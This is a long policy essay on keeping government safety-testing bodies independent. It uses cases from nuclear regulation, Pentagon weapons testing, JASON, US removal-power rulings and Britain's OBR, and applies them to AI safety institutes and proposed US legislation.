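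The laboratories' safety research was cut by about a quarter up to 1971, and within a few years they were doing safety research for a new regulator. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, an opinion article in Physics Today, therefore overstates the case when it says this research was cut back and then ended because officials thought it unnecessary or something industry could do. The article also says that Shaw hardly consulted the laboratories' senior staff, which fits Walker's account of him ignoring requests from his own agency's licensing staff.

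Because Union Carbide employed Weinberg, the AEC could have him removed without dismissing him itself or giving a public reason. Having a contractor run a laboratory does little to protect it from the government if the government is the contractor's only customer for that work.

### Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore

The AEC set up a biomedical programme at Livermore in 1963 to study what radiation does to people, and recruited John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had been Seaborg's student, to lead it. In 1969 one of Gofman's group leaders, Arthur Tamplin, reviewed a claim that fallout from nuclear tests had killed enormous numbers of infants. He thought the claimed number was at least a hundred times too high, but his own upper estimate was still 8,000 deaths before birth and 4,000 in infancy.

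John Totter, who ran biology and medicine at the AEC, liked the criticism but not the estimate. He suggested that Tamplin move the estimate to a technical journal, away from general readers. Tamplin refused and published both together.

That autumn Gofman and Tamplin turned to nuclear power. Federal rules allowed the population an average dose of 0.17 rads a year. The two men calculated that if everyone in the United States received that dose, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year, and they asked for the limit to be cut to a tenth of that level. They later raised their estimate to 32,000 and demanded zero emissions.

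Most radiation experts rejected these figures. Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from high doses to low ones, and no plausible number of power stations could have exposed the whole country to the legal limit. One critic said they had given a "fictitious dose" to a "fictitious population". But the law allowed industry to expose people up to that limit, so it was fair to ask what would happen if it did. Walker criticizes the pair for calling their opponents liars and incompetents, which lost them support among scientists.

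The commissioners discussed requiring laboratory scientists to clear public statements with the AEC. Seaborg argued against it, and they agreed to leave criticism to other scientists. At Livermore, however, associate director Roger Batzel pressed Tamplin to revise a conference paper that called for a halt to new nuclear plants. In July 1970 the *Washington Post* reported that Tamplin had lost eleven of his twelve staff and Gofman had lost two of twelve.

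Livermore and the AEC blamed budget cuts and scientific priorities. Every laboratory did face cuts that year, but Tamplin's were far out of proportion, and the AEC had not questioned the value of his work before he spoke up. Walker concludes that the cut was retaliation. It came about nine months after the two men first presented their cancer estimate. Gofman's position took longer to collapse. According to The Nation's *John Gofman’s Nuclear Courage*, the AEC later threatened his $250,000 for cancer research, the National Cancer Institute turned him down for a replacement grant, and he went back to Berkeley. (The magazine dates the loss of Tamplin's staff to 1972, which is probably a mistake, since the *Post* had reported it two years earlier.)

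In June 1971 the AEC proposed design targets for power stations that effectively cut the public's permitted exposure a hundredfold. Gofman and Tamplin had first asked for a tenfold cut. The AEC's licensing staff had started work on tighter standards before the controversy began, but the Joint Committee had blocked numerical targets in early 1970. The controversy helped the commissioners override the committee a year later. Gofman and Tamplin affected policy through newspapers and Senate hearings, but nothing in the AEC's structure protected their research. Legislative oversight didn't help them either, because the legislators responsible for it wanted nuclear power as much as the agency did.

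### How Congress split the commission

By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate its regulation from its promotion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) cites growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the two jobs. The bill's other purpose was to develop energy. The Arab oil embargo had made energy urgent, and President Nixon wanted one strong agency to develop new sources.

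President Ford signed the Act in October 1974. The NRC took over licensing and safety the following January, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) got the rest, including the national laboratories. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) gives their initial sizes:

| | NRC | ERDA |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $140 million | $4,193 million |
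| Staff | About 1,900 | 7,124 |

Congress also gave the NRC an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, because the NRC would otherwise have had to ask the promoter for its evidence, as the AEC's licensing staff had asked Shaw. Lee Gossick, the NRC's chief manager, explained in a transcript published by the NRC that the office would do "confirmatory assessment". A company or ERDA would develop a reactor and supply data to show that it was safe, and the office would commission its own experiments to check. Other federal agencies had to cooperate. The office had no laboratories of its own, so it paid ERDA's laboratories to do much of the work, but it could decide what to pay for.

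The NRC's research office funded LOFT, which ran its first nuclear test in December 1978. The emergency cooling worked, and the fuel stayed cooler than computer models had predicted. The alarm of 1971 had therefore been excessive, as the manufacturers had always said, but showing this took an experiment that the AEC had let fall behind schedule.

The separation has lasted, and the law protected the research office from the promoters of nuclear power, but not from the NRC's own commissioners or from Congress. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, and *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) reports that both the department and the NRC survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s. The research office's budget peaked around the same time and had fallen by more than half by the late 1990s. The fall is not evidence of political pressure, since it happened partly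 because large experiments such as LOFT had ended and American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. But the 1974 Act set no minimum budget, and it lets the commissioners remove the office's director whenever they like. Since 1990 Congress has also made the NRC recover most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, which gives those companies a reason to argue for less research.

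### The Pentagon's test office

Congress chose a different solution for weapons. The armed services tested their own purchases, and members of Congress suspected that the tests were too easy and that they were not hearing about the failures. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Operational testing checks whether a weapon works in conditions like those of combat, with ordinary soldiers using it, and not just whether it meets its specifications.

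The Operational Test and Evaluation office sits inside the Defense Department, whose leaders want the weapons, so Congress gave it legal protection. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms them, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director may take concerns to the defense secretary without anyone else's approval, and also reports to Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. The law also calls for the director to have sufficient staff but does not specify a number.

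On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The office had previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026)). Hegseth also ended its contractor support within seven days. He put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, in temporary charge, and Quade carried out the cuts. Quade came from one of the services the office oversees, and the Senate had no say in his appointment.

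Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Some duplication is likely, since the services have their own test organisations. But in October 2025 two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, complained that there was no evidence the department had assessed the consequences (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025)).

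The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has since done so. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its 2025 list. Even if all 30 remaining civilians assessed weapons, each would have almost six programmes, compared with fewer than two before, and some of them do administrative work. Staff told the auditors that they were covering types of weapon they didn't understand, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth's order had interrupted the contract of the company that held the data.

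The word "non-statutory" in Hegseth's memo mattered because the law does not cover all programmes equally clearly. The office still oversees the largest programmes, as the law requires, but the law is less explicit about a newer fast track for prototypes and quick purchases. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the fast track, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Without an earlier count, that figure does not by itself show a fall, but staff feared that the services would choose the fast track to avoid testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of such programmes, and asked whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

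In June 2026 the office was still analysing its own workload, at Congress's request. In August the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put the staff loss at about 74% and the budget loss at almost 80%. The director's legal powers, including the power to criticise any weapon and the right to report to Congress, are intact after more than forty years. But the director needs staff to find out what is wrong with a weapon, and the defense secretary's memo removed most of them.

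### How the JASON scientists survived

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised the US government on technical and often secret questions since 1960. They choose their own members and do much of their work in the summer. MITRE, a nonprofit company, handles their contract and logistics.

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to add members of its own choosing to the JASON advisory group. The group refused and DARPA stopped sponsoring it, but another Pentagon office took over. In March 2019 that office decided not to renew the contract. The Pentagon attributed this to a change in what it needed to buy and said that JASON might still get individual studies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019). A commentator quoted by Physics World speculated that the group's disagreements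 with government policy had played a part.

The decision also threatened studies for other agencies, which commissioned JASON through the same Pentagon contract (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*). Sharing one contract meant that one office could close the whole group, but it also gave several agencies a reason to object. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear warheads, wanted studies that summer. Its head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, learned more about the cancellation after Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing on 9 April. On 25 April she offered the group an eight-month contract to begin in June.

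Congress made the rescue more durable in December 2019, when it directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON and expected a different office to manage it (FAS (2019)). The 2021 contract that followed had a ceiling of about $47 million and let several agencies order studies, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*. Its ordering period was due to end in August 2026. A separate one-year order worth up to $7 million pays for support for the group through February 2027 (HigherGov's *HQ003426FE078* (2026)), and the Pentagon has been looking for bidders for the next contract.

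The nuclear agency needed answers that it could not easily get elsewhere, and it had its own budget to pay for them. Members of Congress knew JASON and had used its reports. Its scientists had university salaries, so they could wait a few months for a contract, whereas the staff of a full-time institute would have started leaving. JASON also had no equipment or permanent research programme that an interruption could damage.

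### AI testing at the national laboratories

The laboratories that the AEC built now test AI models as well as warheads. Almost no one else can test models for nuclear risks, because much of what is known about nuclear weapon design is secret.

Secrecy complicated Anthropic's work with the NNSA. The agency could not share its secret test questions, and the company would not hand over its users' conversations. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write artificial conversations and train a filter that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. In August 2025 the company said the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests. Since 2023, a centre for AI security research at Oak Ridge has also studied how attackers can deceive or corrupt AI systems.

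The US centre leads the taskforce that ten of the laboratories joined in 2024, but it does not set their programmes. The Energy Department approves each laboratory's plans and supplies most of its money. Other agencies can pay for work there with the department's consent, although the US centre can afford little of it. Laboratory directors may spend a few per cent of their budgets on research they choose, which is the closest the scientists come to setting their own programme.

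The Energy Department is also one of the government's leading promoters of AI. In November 2025 President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery by applying AI to the laboratories' data and computers. In August 2026 the US centre's parent agency joined the mission with projects on manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). None of this shows that anyone has weakened a test, but outsiders would struggle to find out because so many of the tests are secret. The department has a strong reason to take nuclear risks seriously, since it guards the warheads, but less reason to look for faults in the AI systems its own scientists rely on. Proposals to move the US centre to the Energy Department should take this difference into account.

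### Which protections held, and how far AI differs

| Protection | Body | How long it held | What it failed to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment by a contractor | Oak Ridge and Livermore | Months for Tamplin, longer for Gofman and Weinberg | Loss of staff and posts after open disagreement |
| Separate regulator with its own research budget | NRC | Since January 1975 | A large fall in the research budget |
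| Senate-confirmed head who reports to Congress | Pentagon test office | Powers since 1983, staffing until May 2025 | Loss of about three-quarters of its civilian posts |
| Several paying customers and support in Congress | JASON | Through the crises of 2002 and 2019 | Repeated threats of closure |

Moving safety research away from the promoter helped most when its funding moved too. The AEC had already put its licensing staff under a separate director in 1961, and two years later it moved them to a different building, but the staff still had to ask Shaw for experiments. An AI testing body that moved to a neutral department but depended on a technology ministry for computers or staff would be in much the same position.

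These cases are a limited guide to AI. The government owned LOFT and the laboratories, so whoever Congress chose to run the tests had something to test. AI companies own their models and can refuse access, so a badly managed separation could leave a new body with less to test than UK AISI has now.

Unlike AI testers, the nuclear regulator and the weapons testers also have to do their work before certain decisions can go ahead. A utility cannot run a reactor without a licence from the NRC, and the Pentagon cannot put a major weapon into full production until the test director has reported. Closing either office would therefore require a change in the law. A company can release an AI model whether or not UK AISI or the US centre has finished testing it, so a government could close them without stopping any releases.

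AI testing also has to move faster than reactor testing. LOFT's main experiments began more than a decade after the AEC started the project, but the results were still useful because utilities run reactors for forty years or more. An AI model may be out of date within months. If a testing body had to go through another agency's annual budget round for every new experiment, it would spend much of its time on models that few people still used.

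JASON is the least useful comparison for a testing institute, because its members write studies part-time and do not need early access to companies' products. A similar panel could not replace an institute, but it could review the institute's methods, or read its unpublished results and tell a legislature whether they support what ministers say. JASON is also famous partly because it survived, and nobody has counted the advisory groups that lost their only sponsor and shut down.

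## Choosing the legal form and protecting the head from dismissal

Congress established the nuclear regulator and the Pentagon's test office by statute, but no statute protects UK AISI or the US centre. Giving a testing body stronger legal protection requires deciding which changes a minister may make alone and which should need the legislature's consent. The US Supreme Court narrowed the options on 29 June 2026, when it ruled that Congress may not limit the president's power to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

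### Four legal forms

A minister can set up a testing body most quickly by creating a unit inside a department. The minister can abolish the unit just as quickly, and can also rewrite its remit and read its findings before anyone outside does. Employment law may give the head some protection, but usually as compensation or another post. The White House removed Collin Burns from the US centre after four days.

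A legislature can instead name the body in a statute, list its duties there, and leave it inside the department. The minister then needs new legislation to close the body, and someone has to perform the listed duties. Vague duties give little protection, since a department could satisfy a duty to evaluate AI systems by testing one a year. The minister normally still appoints the director, and the body's drafts still pass through the department.

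A statutory agency with its own board is a separate legal body. Ministers choose some or all of the board, and the board supervises the head and sees the findings first. Britain's research funder ARIA has this form. The 2022 Act that created ARIA bars ministers from dissolving it for ten years, after which they may do so by regulations. The Act also lets ministers give ARIA directions on grounds of national security. That power hardly affects most of ARIA's programmes, but in an AI testing body it could cover nearly all of the staff's work.

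The fourth form is the American federally funded research and development centre, in which a university, company or nonprofit runs a laboratory under a long-term contract with a sponsoring agency. Most of the Energy Department's laboratories work this way. The agency agrees the programme, usually sees important results early, and can let the contract lapse. The contractor employs the director, so the law on dismissing government officials does not apply. Alvin Weinberg still lost his post as director of Oak Ridge under this arrangement.

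### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed him to dismiss commissioners only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the FTC.

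The Supreme Court overruled that 1935 decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to use it and cannot be responsible for those he is unable to dismiss. He argued that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789 and that the Court had confirmed it in *Myers v. United States* (1926). The 1935 justices had avoided the *Myers* rule by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", labels that Roberts thought had never made much sense. He wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The FTC does this when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court.

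The historical case rests on the same accountability argument that Rothschild made for ministers in 1971. Voters can punish a president for what an agency does only if the president controls it. Roberts added that protecting officials from the president does not remove them from politics and often makes them more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had been creating independent agencies for well over a century and that the text of the Constitution does not mention dismissal. According to the ABA Journal, she predicted "chaos" as a result of the ruling.

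The Court ruled only on FTC commissioners, but dozens of other boards have the same protection from dismissal in nearly the same words. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes those provisions as "on precarious legal footing". One such board runs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Trump had already dismissed one of its members in June 2025. The 1974 separation of reactor safety from the promotion of nuclear power remains in place, but a president who wants faster licensing can now probably replace the people who decide on licences.

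Congress still has some weaker tools. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate confirmation of the head, a minimum number of members for a valid decision, votes that need more than a bare majority, and rules of procedure that agencies must follow. Most of these make it harder for a president to install a compliant successor, but none protects the current head from dismissal. An administration can also easily avoid Senate confirmation for a while by appointing a temporary director, as Pete Hegseth did at the Pentagon's test office.

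### What the Federal Reserve exception rests on

On the same day, the Court protected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from this rule. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices let her stay while she fights the dismissal. They held that Congress may limit the reasons for dismissing a governor, and that the president must first give the governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

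The exception rests on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses created. The banks influenced the currency, and presidents did not fully control them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority took the banks as proof that the founders wanted monetary policy free of political interference, and treated the Federal Reserve as their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The government had not asked the Court to strike down the Federal Reserve's protection.

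The practical reason for an independent central bank applies well to AI testing. A president facing an election would like low interest rates and news that the country's best AI models are safe, and satisfying either wish may harm the public later. But the justices did not create a general exception for jobs that politicians are tempted to distort. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts may now ask whether other protected offices have a precedent from the founding era. The nearest one for AI testing is probably the setting of standard weights and measures, which the Constitution assigns to Congress. Early Congresses took their advice on this from secretaries of state, whom presidents could dismiss at will, so the precedent weakens the case for protecting the head of a testing institute more than it supports it.

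### Is testing and advising an executive power?

The US centre makes no rules, fines nobody and tests American companies' models only if they agree. A lawyer defending for-cause protection for its director would begin with these facts, because they show that the centre does not execute anything "against private parties". Roberts also accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. He cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. A body that measured what AI models can do and reported the results to Congress would fit that description.

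The lawyer on the other side would argue that the centre helps the executive, because it sits in the Commerce Department, negotiates agreements on behalf of the government and advises the president's officials. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". On this reading, advice to the executive is part of the executive's work even if nobody has to follow it. An article in the National Law Review concludes that the room left for investigative bodies "appears narrow". It notes that Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk included the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. If the board's members have lost their protection, an AI testing body would be unlikely to keep its own.

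The second argument is stronger as long as the centre stays where it is. The first would be much stronger if Congress moved the testers into the legislative branch, alongside its auditors at the GAO. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the opinion leaves open the question of such bodies. But a congressional testing office would have trouble getting classified help from the NSA, and companies might not trust it with unreleased models. It would also depend on the goodwill of Congress, which stopped funding its own advisers on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

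Another route may be possible because the centre's director does not head an agency. The commerce secretary appoints the director, who is therefore at most an "inferior officer", an official who works under a more senior one. The Court has twice upheld limits on dismissing certain inferior officers, and it did not overrule those cases in June. *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, warns that the ruling invites challenges to them. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language is "exceptionally broad".

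The question may matter less than it seems. Another National Law Review article points out that the president can order the head of an agency to dismiss a subordinate, and can dismiss the head for refusing. The article is right that a secretary would have to give way to the president. But if a valid statute required a cause for the dismissal, the secretary would still have to state one, and a judge could examine it.

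But litigation is slow. Fifteen months passed between Slaughter's dismissal and the ruling, and the Court kept her out of office for most of that time. If a testing director won her case after fifteen months, companies would already have replaced every model her staff were testing when she left. For-cause protection for the director would still be worth including in a bill, since it has little downside, but the design of an American institute should not depend on it.

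### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill in the House on 18 June 2026 to establish the US centre in law. The House science committee passed it a week later, the last action listed on the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee's *Full Committee Markup* records the vote as 29 to 0. The bill will lapse if it is not law by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

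The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went before the committee, would keep the centre inside NIST and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A later secretary could not close or rename it without Congress. The director would have to evaluate advanced systems from both American companies and foreign adversaries, so a secretary could not lawfully limit testing to Chinese models. The director would also have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

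The protection falls well short of independence. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. Publishing an evaluation would be optional. The duty to test would apply to "covered" systems. NIST officials would define that term after consulting other agencies, so they could shrink the duty by narrowing the definition. If they did, it is hard to see who could sue. The whole section would expire after five years.

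Legislators can protect only the work they think to list. The committee added research on explaining the behaviour of AI systems, standards for AI agents, and monitoring of AI that does AI research, all of which bear on loss of control. The sponsor of a proposal for child safety assessments withdrew it. The centre's general task of measuring AI risks allows tests for discrimination, but the bill does not require them. The bill would also let the centre hire at most 15 experts on special terms. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this cap, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right number.

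The bill would therefore guard against a secretary who wanted to abolish the centre or stop testing altogether. It would not have protected Burns or stopped officials from telling the centre to hold back its reports.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Obernolte also drafted a much larger measure with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would give the centre 27 duties. One is to develop tools for detecting and labelling AI-made content, a task Lutnick dropped from the remit in 2025.

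The centre's most important duty is to license auditors. Large AI developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed organisation to check that they follow it. The centre would set the auditors' qualifications and rules on conflicts of interest, review their findings, suspend bad auditors and refer cases to the attorney general. Transformer notes that companies would not have to do what their auditors recommend.

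Licensing would probably protect the centre better than anything in the smaller bill. Companies could not meet their legal duties without licensed auditors, so a president who shut the centre would create a problem for the whole industry. The nuclear regulator has the same advantage, because utilities need its licences. But disciplining auditors and sending cases for prosecution are executive powers on any reading of *Slaughter*, so Congress would more or less give up the argument for protecting the director from dismissal if it gave the centre this work. Under the draft, the secretary would appoint the director without any limit on dismissal, and the section would expire after three years.

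Obernolte and Trahan have not introduced their discussion draft, so it has no legal standing. They released it in June 2026 with a clause that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer reported that this clause was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have been trying to pass parts of it separately, including the AI Security and Innovation Act.

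### Moving the centre out of NIST

The larger draft would have the commerce secretary set up the centre without placing it in NIST, which Transformer interprets as moving it elsewhere in the department. The smaller bill would allow but not require the secretary to study such a move. Some House members have privately discussed putting the centre under the Energy, State or Defense Department instead, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. These discussions have not led to a bill. Transformer did not expect the centre to leave NIST soon.

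Supporters of a move have a recent example of how little influence the centre has. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, which a unit several layers down in a standards agency was unlikely to win.

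A more senior office would not necessarily be more independent. An office that reports directly to the commerce secretary has more influence, but the secretary can also see its drafts more easily. Having NIST between the centre and the secretary slows the centre down, but NIST's staff have a professional interest in accurate measurement and might object if someone asked for a different result. Moving the centre to the Defense or Energy Department would replace a parent department that promotes AI companies with one that is a major user of their products.

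Two proposals would raise the centre's standing without moving it. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers propose that it lead the government's work on AI risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* would make the director, by law, the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the power to call emergency meetings of senior security officials. It also proposes a review by the GAO after three years and a separate study of the centre's scientific rigour by the National Academies. The commerce secretary would not choose these reviewers, who could notice if the centre had become timid in its testing. A president could still dismiss a director who brought unwelcome news, and would have more reason to notice one who advised him directly.

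### A contractor-run national AI laboratory

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a second memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a federally funded research centre under the Commerce Department. It argues mainly that this would help with recruitment. New PhDs who join an AI company often earn twice the usual federal pay cap, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A contractor could pay more than the civil service and offer scientists the freedom to publish, which many company researchers lack.

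The department would first have to show that it has enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work and that no existing body meets the need. It would then announce its plans and choose a contractor, which has taken about 18 months in recent cases. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo compares a full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. The US centre would stay in NIST and help to oversee the laboratory.

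The memo cites a panel of experts who thought that the best sponsors decide "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory. This is close to the rule that funders may choose questions but not answers, and a contract is a good place to state that rule. The contractor would also give scientists some protection from officials. The president could not dismiss the laboratory's director, and an official who wanted her removed would have to pressure the contractor, who might refuse.

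The contractors at Oak Ridge and Livermore did not refuse. A university with many sources of income might resist longer than Union Carbide did, but it would still want its contract renewed. According to the memo, the Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and people then complained of micromanagement. The Commerce Department would also expect this laboratory to support American exports, so contracting out the work would not remove the conflict between promoting AI and testing it. Companies give the US centre their unreleased models under agreements with the government, and they might not trust a contractor with them.

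The laboratory remains a think tank's proposal, and neither of Obernolte's texts would create it. The proposal would protect researchers' pay and day-to-day methods fairly well, but it leaves open who decides whether to publish and what happens when the contract ends.

### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain already has a small public body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose job is to tell ministers things they may not want to hear. Until 2010 the Treasury made the official economic forecasts, and chancellors had a reason to prefer optimistic ones. George Osborne, then chancellor, gave the forecasting to the newly created OBR, and Parliament gave it a legal basis in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011.

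The Act gives the OBR one main duty, "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". It has "complete discretion" over how it does so, must publish its reports and lay them before Parliament, and has a right to any government information it reasonably needs. But it must take the government's policies as given and may not assess alternatives, which makes it hard for a chancellor to accuse it of political motives.

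The chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair, and may dismiss the chair only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Congress could not require its own consent for dismissals, because in *Myers* the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent to dismiss a postmaster. The British Parliament faces no such restriction and can limit ministers' powers as it likes.

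In September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, the new chancellor, announced the largest tax cuts in decades without an OBR forecast. The OBR had sent him a draft on his first day and offered to update it, but the law let him choose when to request a forecast. Government borrowing costs jumped, the Bank of England had to step in to protect pension funds, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. Investors disliked the policy itself, and the missing forecast made them trust it less. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act that requires a forecast alongside any very large tax or spending plan and lets the OBR produce one if the Treasury doesn't request it.

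The OBR's legal right to ask for information also proved to be of limited use when it didn't know that the information existed. In 2024 it found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' spending before that year's March Budget. AI testers would have the same difficulty with companies, and it would be worse because they have no such right.

In November 2025 the OBR made a serious mistake when its analysis of the Budget became available online before the chancellor delivered it. Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned five days later. The committee's veto didn't apply, because nobody dismissed him. A veto over dismissal can't protect a head who feels obliged to resign, and it doesn't need to when the institution has failed.

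Parliament could give UK AISI similar terms in a short Act. The Act would require the institute to examine and report on the risks of the most capable AI systems, let it choose its methods, and require a select committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the director. The comparison with the OBR is imperfect, because a missing safety evaluation would attract much less notice than a missing Budget forecast. Investors sold government bonds within days of Kwarteng's mini-budget, but no similar sell-off would follow if a minister ignored a safety test. The OBR also gets most of its data from the government, which Parliament can order to cooperate, while UK AISI needs models from mostly American companies. Even so, a minister can now drop loss of control from the institute's work by announcing it in a speech, and under the Act would have to ask Parliament to change the law.

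### Forms and levers

The table leaves out money because none of these forms sets the budget. The OBR entry shows how much a detailed statute can add to the ordinary agency model.

| Form | Who can abolish it | Who can change its remit | Who can dismiss its head | Who sees findings first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit created by ministerial decision (UK AISI, the US centre) | Ministers, or the president and commerce secretary | The same people | The same people, or senior officials | The department |
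| Body named in statute inside a department (AI Security and Innovation Act) | The legislature, or nobody if the law simply expires | The legislature for listed duties, the department for priorities | The department's head | The department |
| Statutory agency with its own board (ARIA) | Parliament until 2032, then ministers by regulations | Parliament, though ministers can give national security directions | The board, whose chair ministers choose | The agency |
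| Statutory agency with a parliamentary veto (OBR) | Parliament | Parliament | The chancellor, for stated reasons and with a committee's consent | The OBR, then ministers shortly before publication |
| Contractor-run research centre (proposed national AI laboratory) | The sponsoring agency, by ending the contract | The agency, through the contract | The contractor, perhaps under pressure from the agency | The contractor, then usually the agency |

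## Setting the terms of the money

A statute can fix an institute's duties for decades, but the legislature still votes on its funding, usually every year. In 2025, the Pentagon's test office kept its legal powers but lost most of its staff. Funding terms can make this kind of pressure slower and easier to see. But any term that restricts a funder also makes it harder to stop paying for bad work.

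### Annual or multi-year money

An institute funded one year at a time faces a decision about its future every year. Managers know when that decision is due and will be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result just before it, even if no minister has threatened them. A five-year grant makes these decisions less frequent and lets the institute offer longer contracts to people whom AI companies would like to hire. However, the funder may have to keep supporting a failing institute, and a whole line of AI research can become pointless in five years.

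Funders can get round a multi-year promise by attaching a review to it. The Turing Institute had a grant running to 2029 when Peter Kyle wrote to its chair, but he pointed to a possible review in 2026. A funder can also keep to the exact terms of the promise and take the money from somewhere else.

Something like this happened to British science after 2010. The government was cutting most departments, but it promised to hold the research budget at £4.6 billion a year for four years and ring-fenced it, so that officials could not spend it on anything else. The promise held in cash terms, partly because the same coalition stayed in office. But inflation cut the budget's value by roughly a tenth, and the ring fence excluded buildings and equipment, on which ministers initially cut spending by about 40%. They later put money back by announcing funding for projects they liked, such as £50 million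 for the material graphene in 2011. This gave ministers more say over what equipment the country bought, though researchers still had a steady budget for salaries.

An American promise of money for NIST proved less reliable. Congress first authorises spending, which sets how much an agency may receive over several years, and then appropriates the money year by year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised bigger budgets for NIST, but in 2024 legislators reserved so much of NIST's money for their own projects that its core programmes lost almost $100 million, according to Tech Policy Press' *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation*. Since NIST is the US centre's parent, a bill that authorised five years of money for the centre would be a weak guarantee.

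### Core or project money

With core funding, managers can start testing a new model the week it comes out. With project funding, they may have to write a proposal first. A project funder can also end one unwelcome line of work by declining to renew it, which few outsiders will notice. A core funder who dislikes one study has to threaten the whole institute's funding, which is much more conspicuous.

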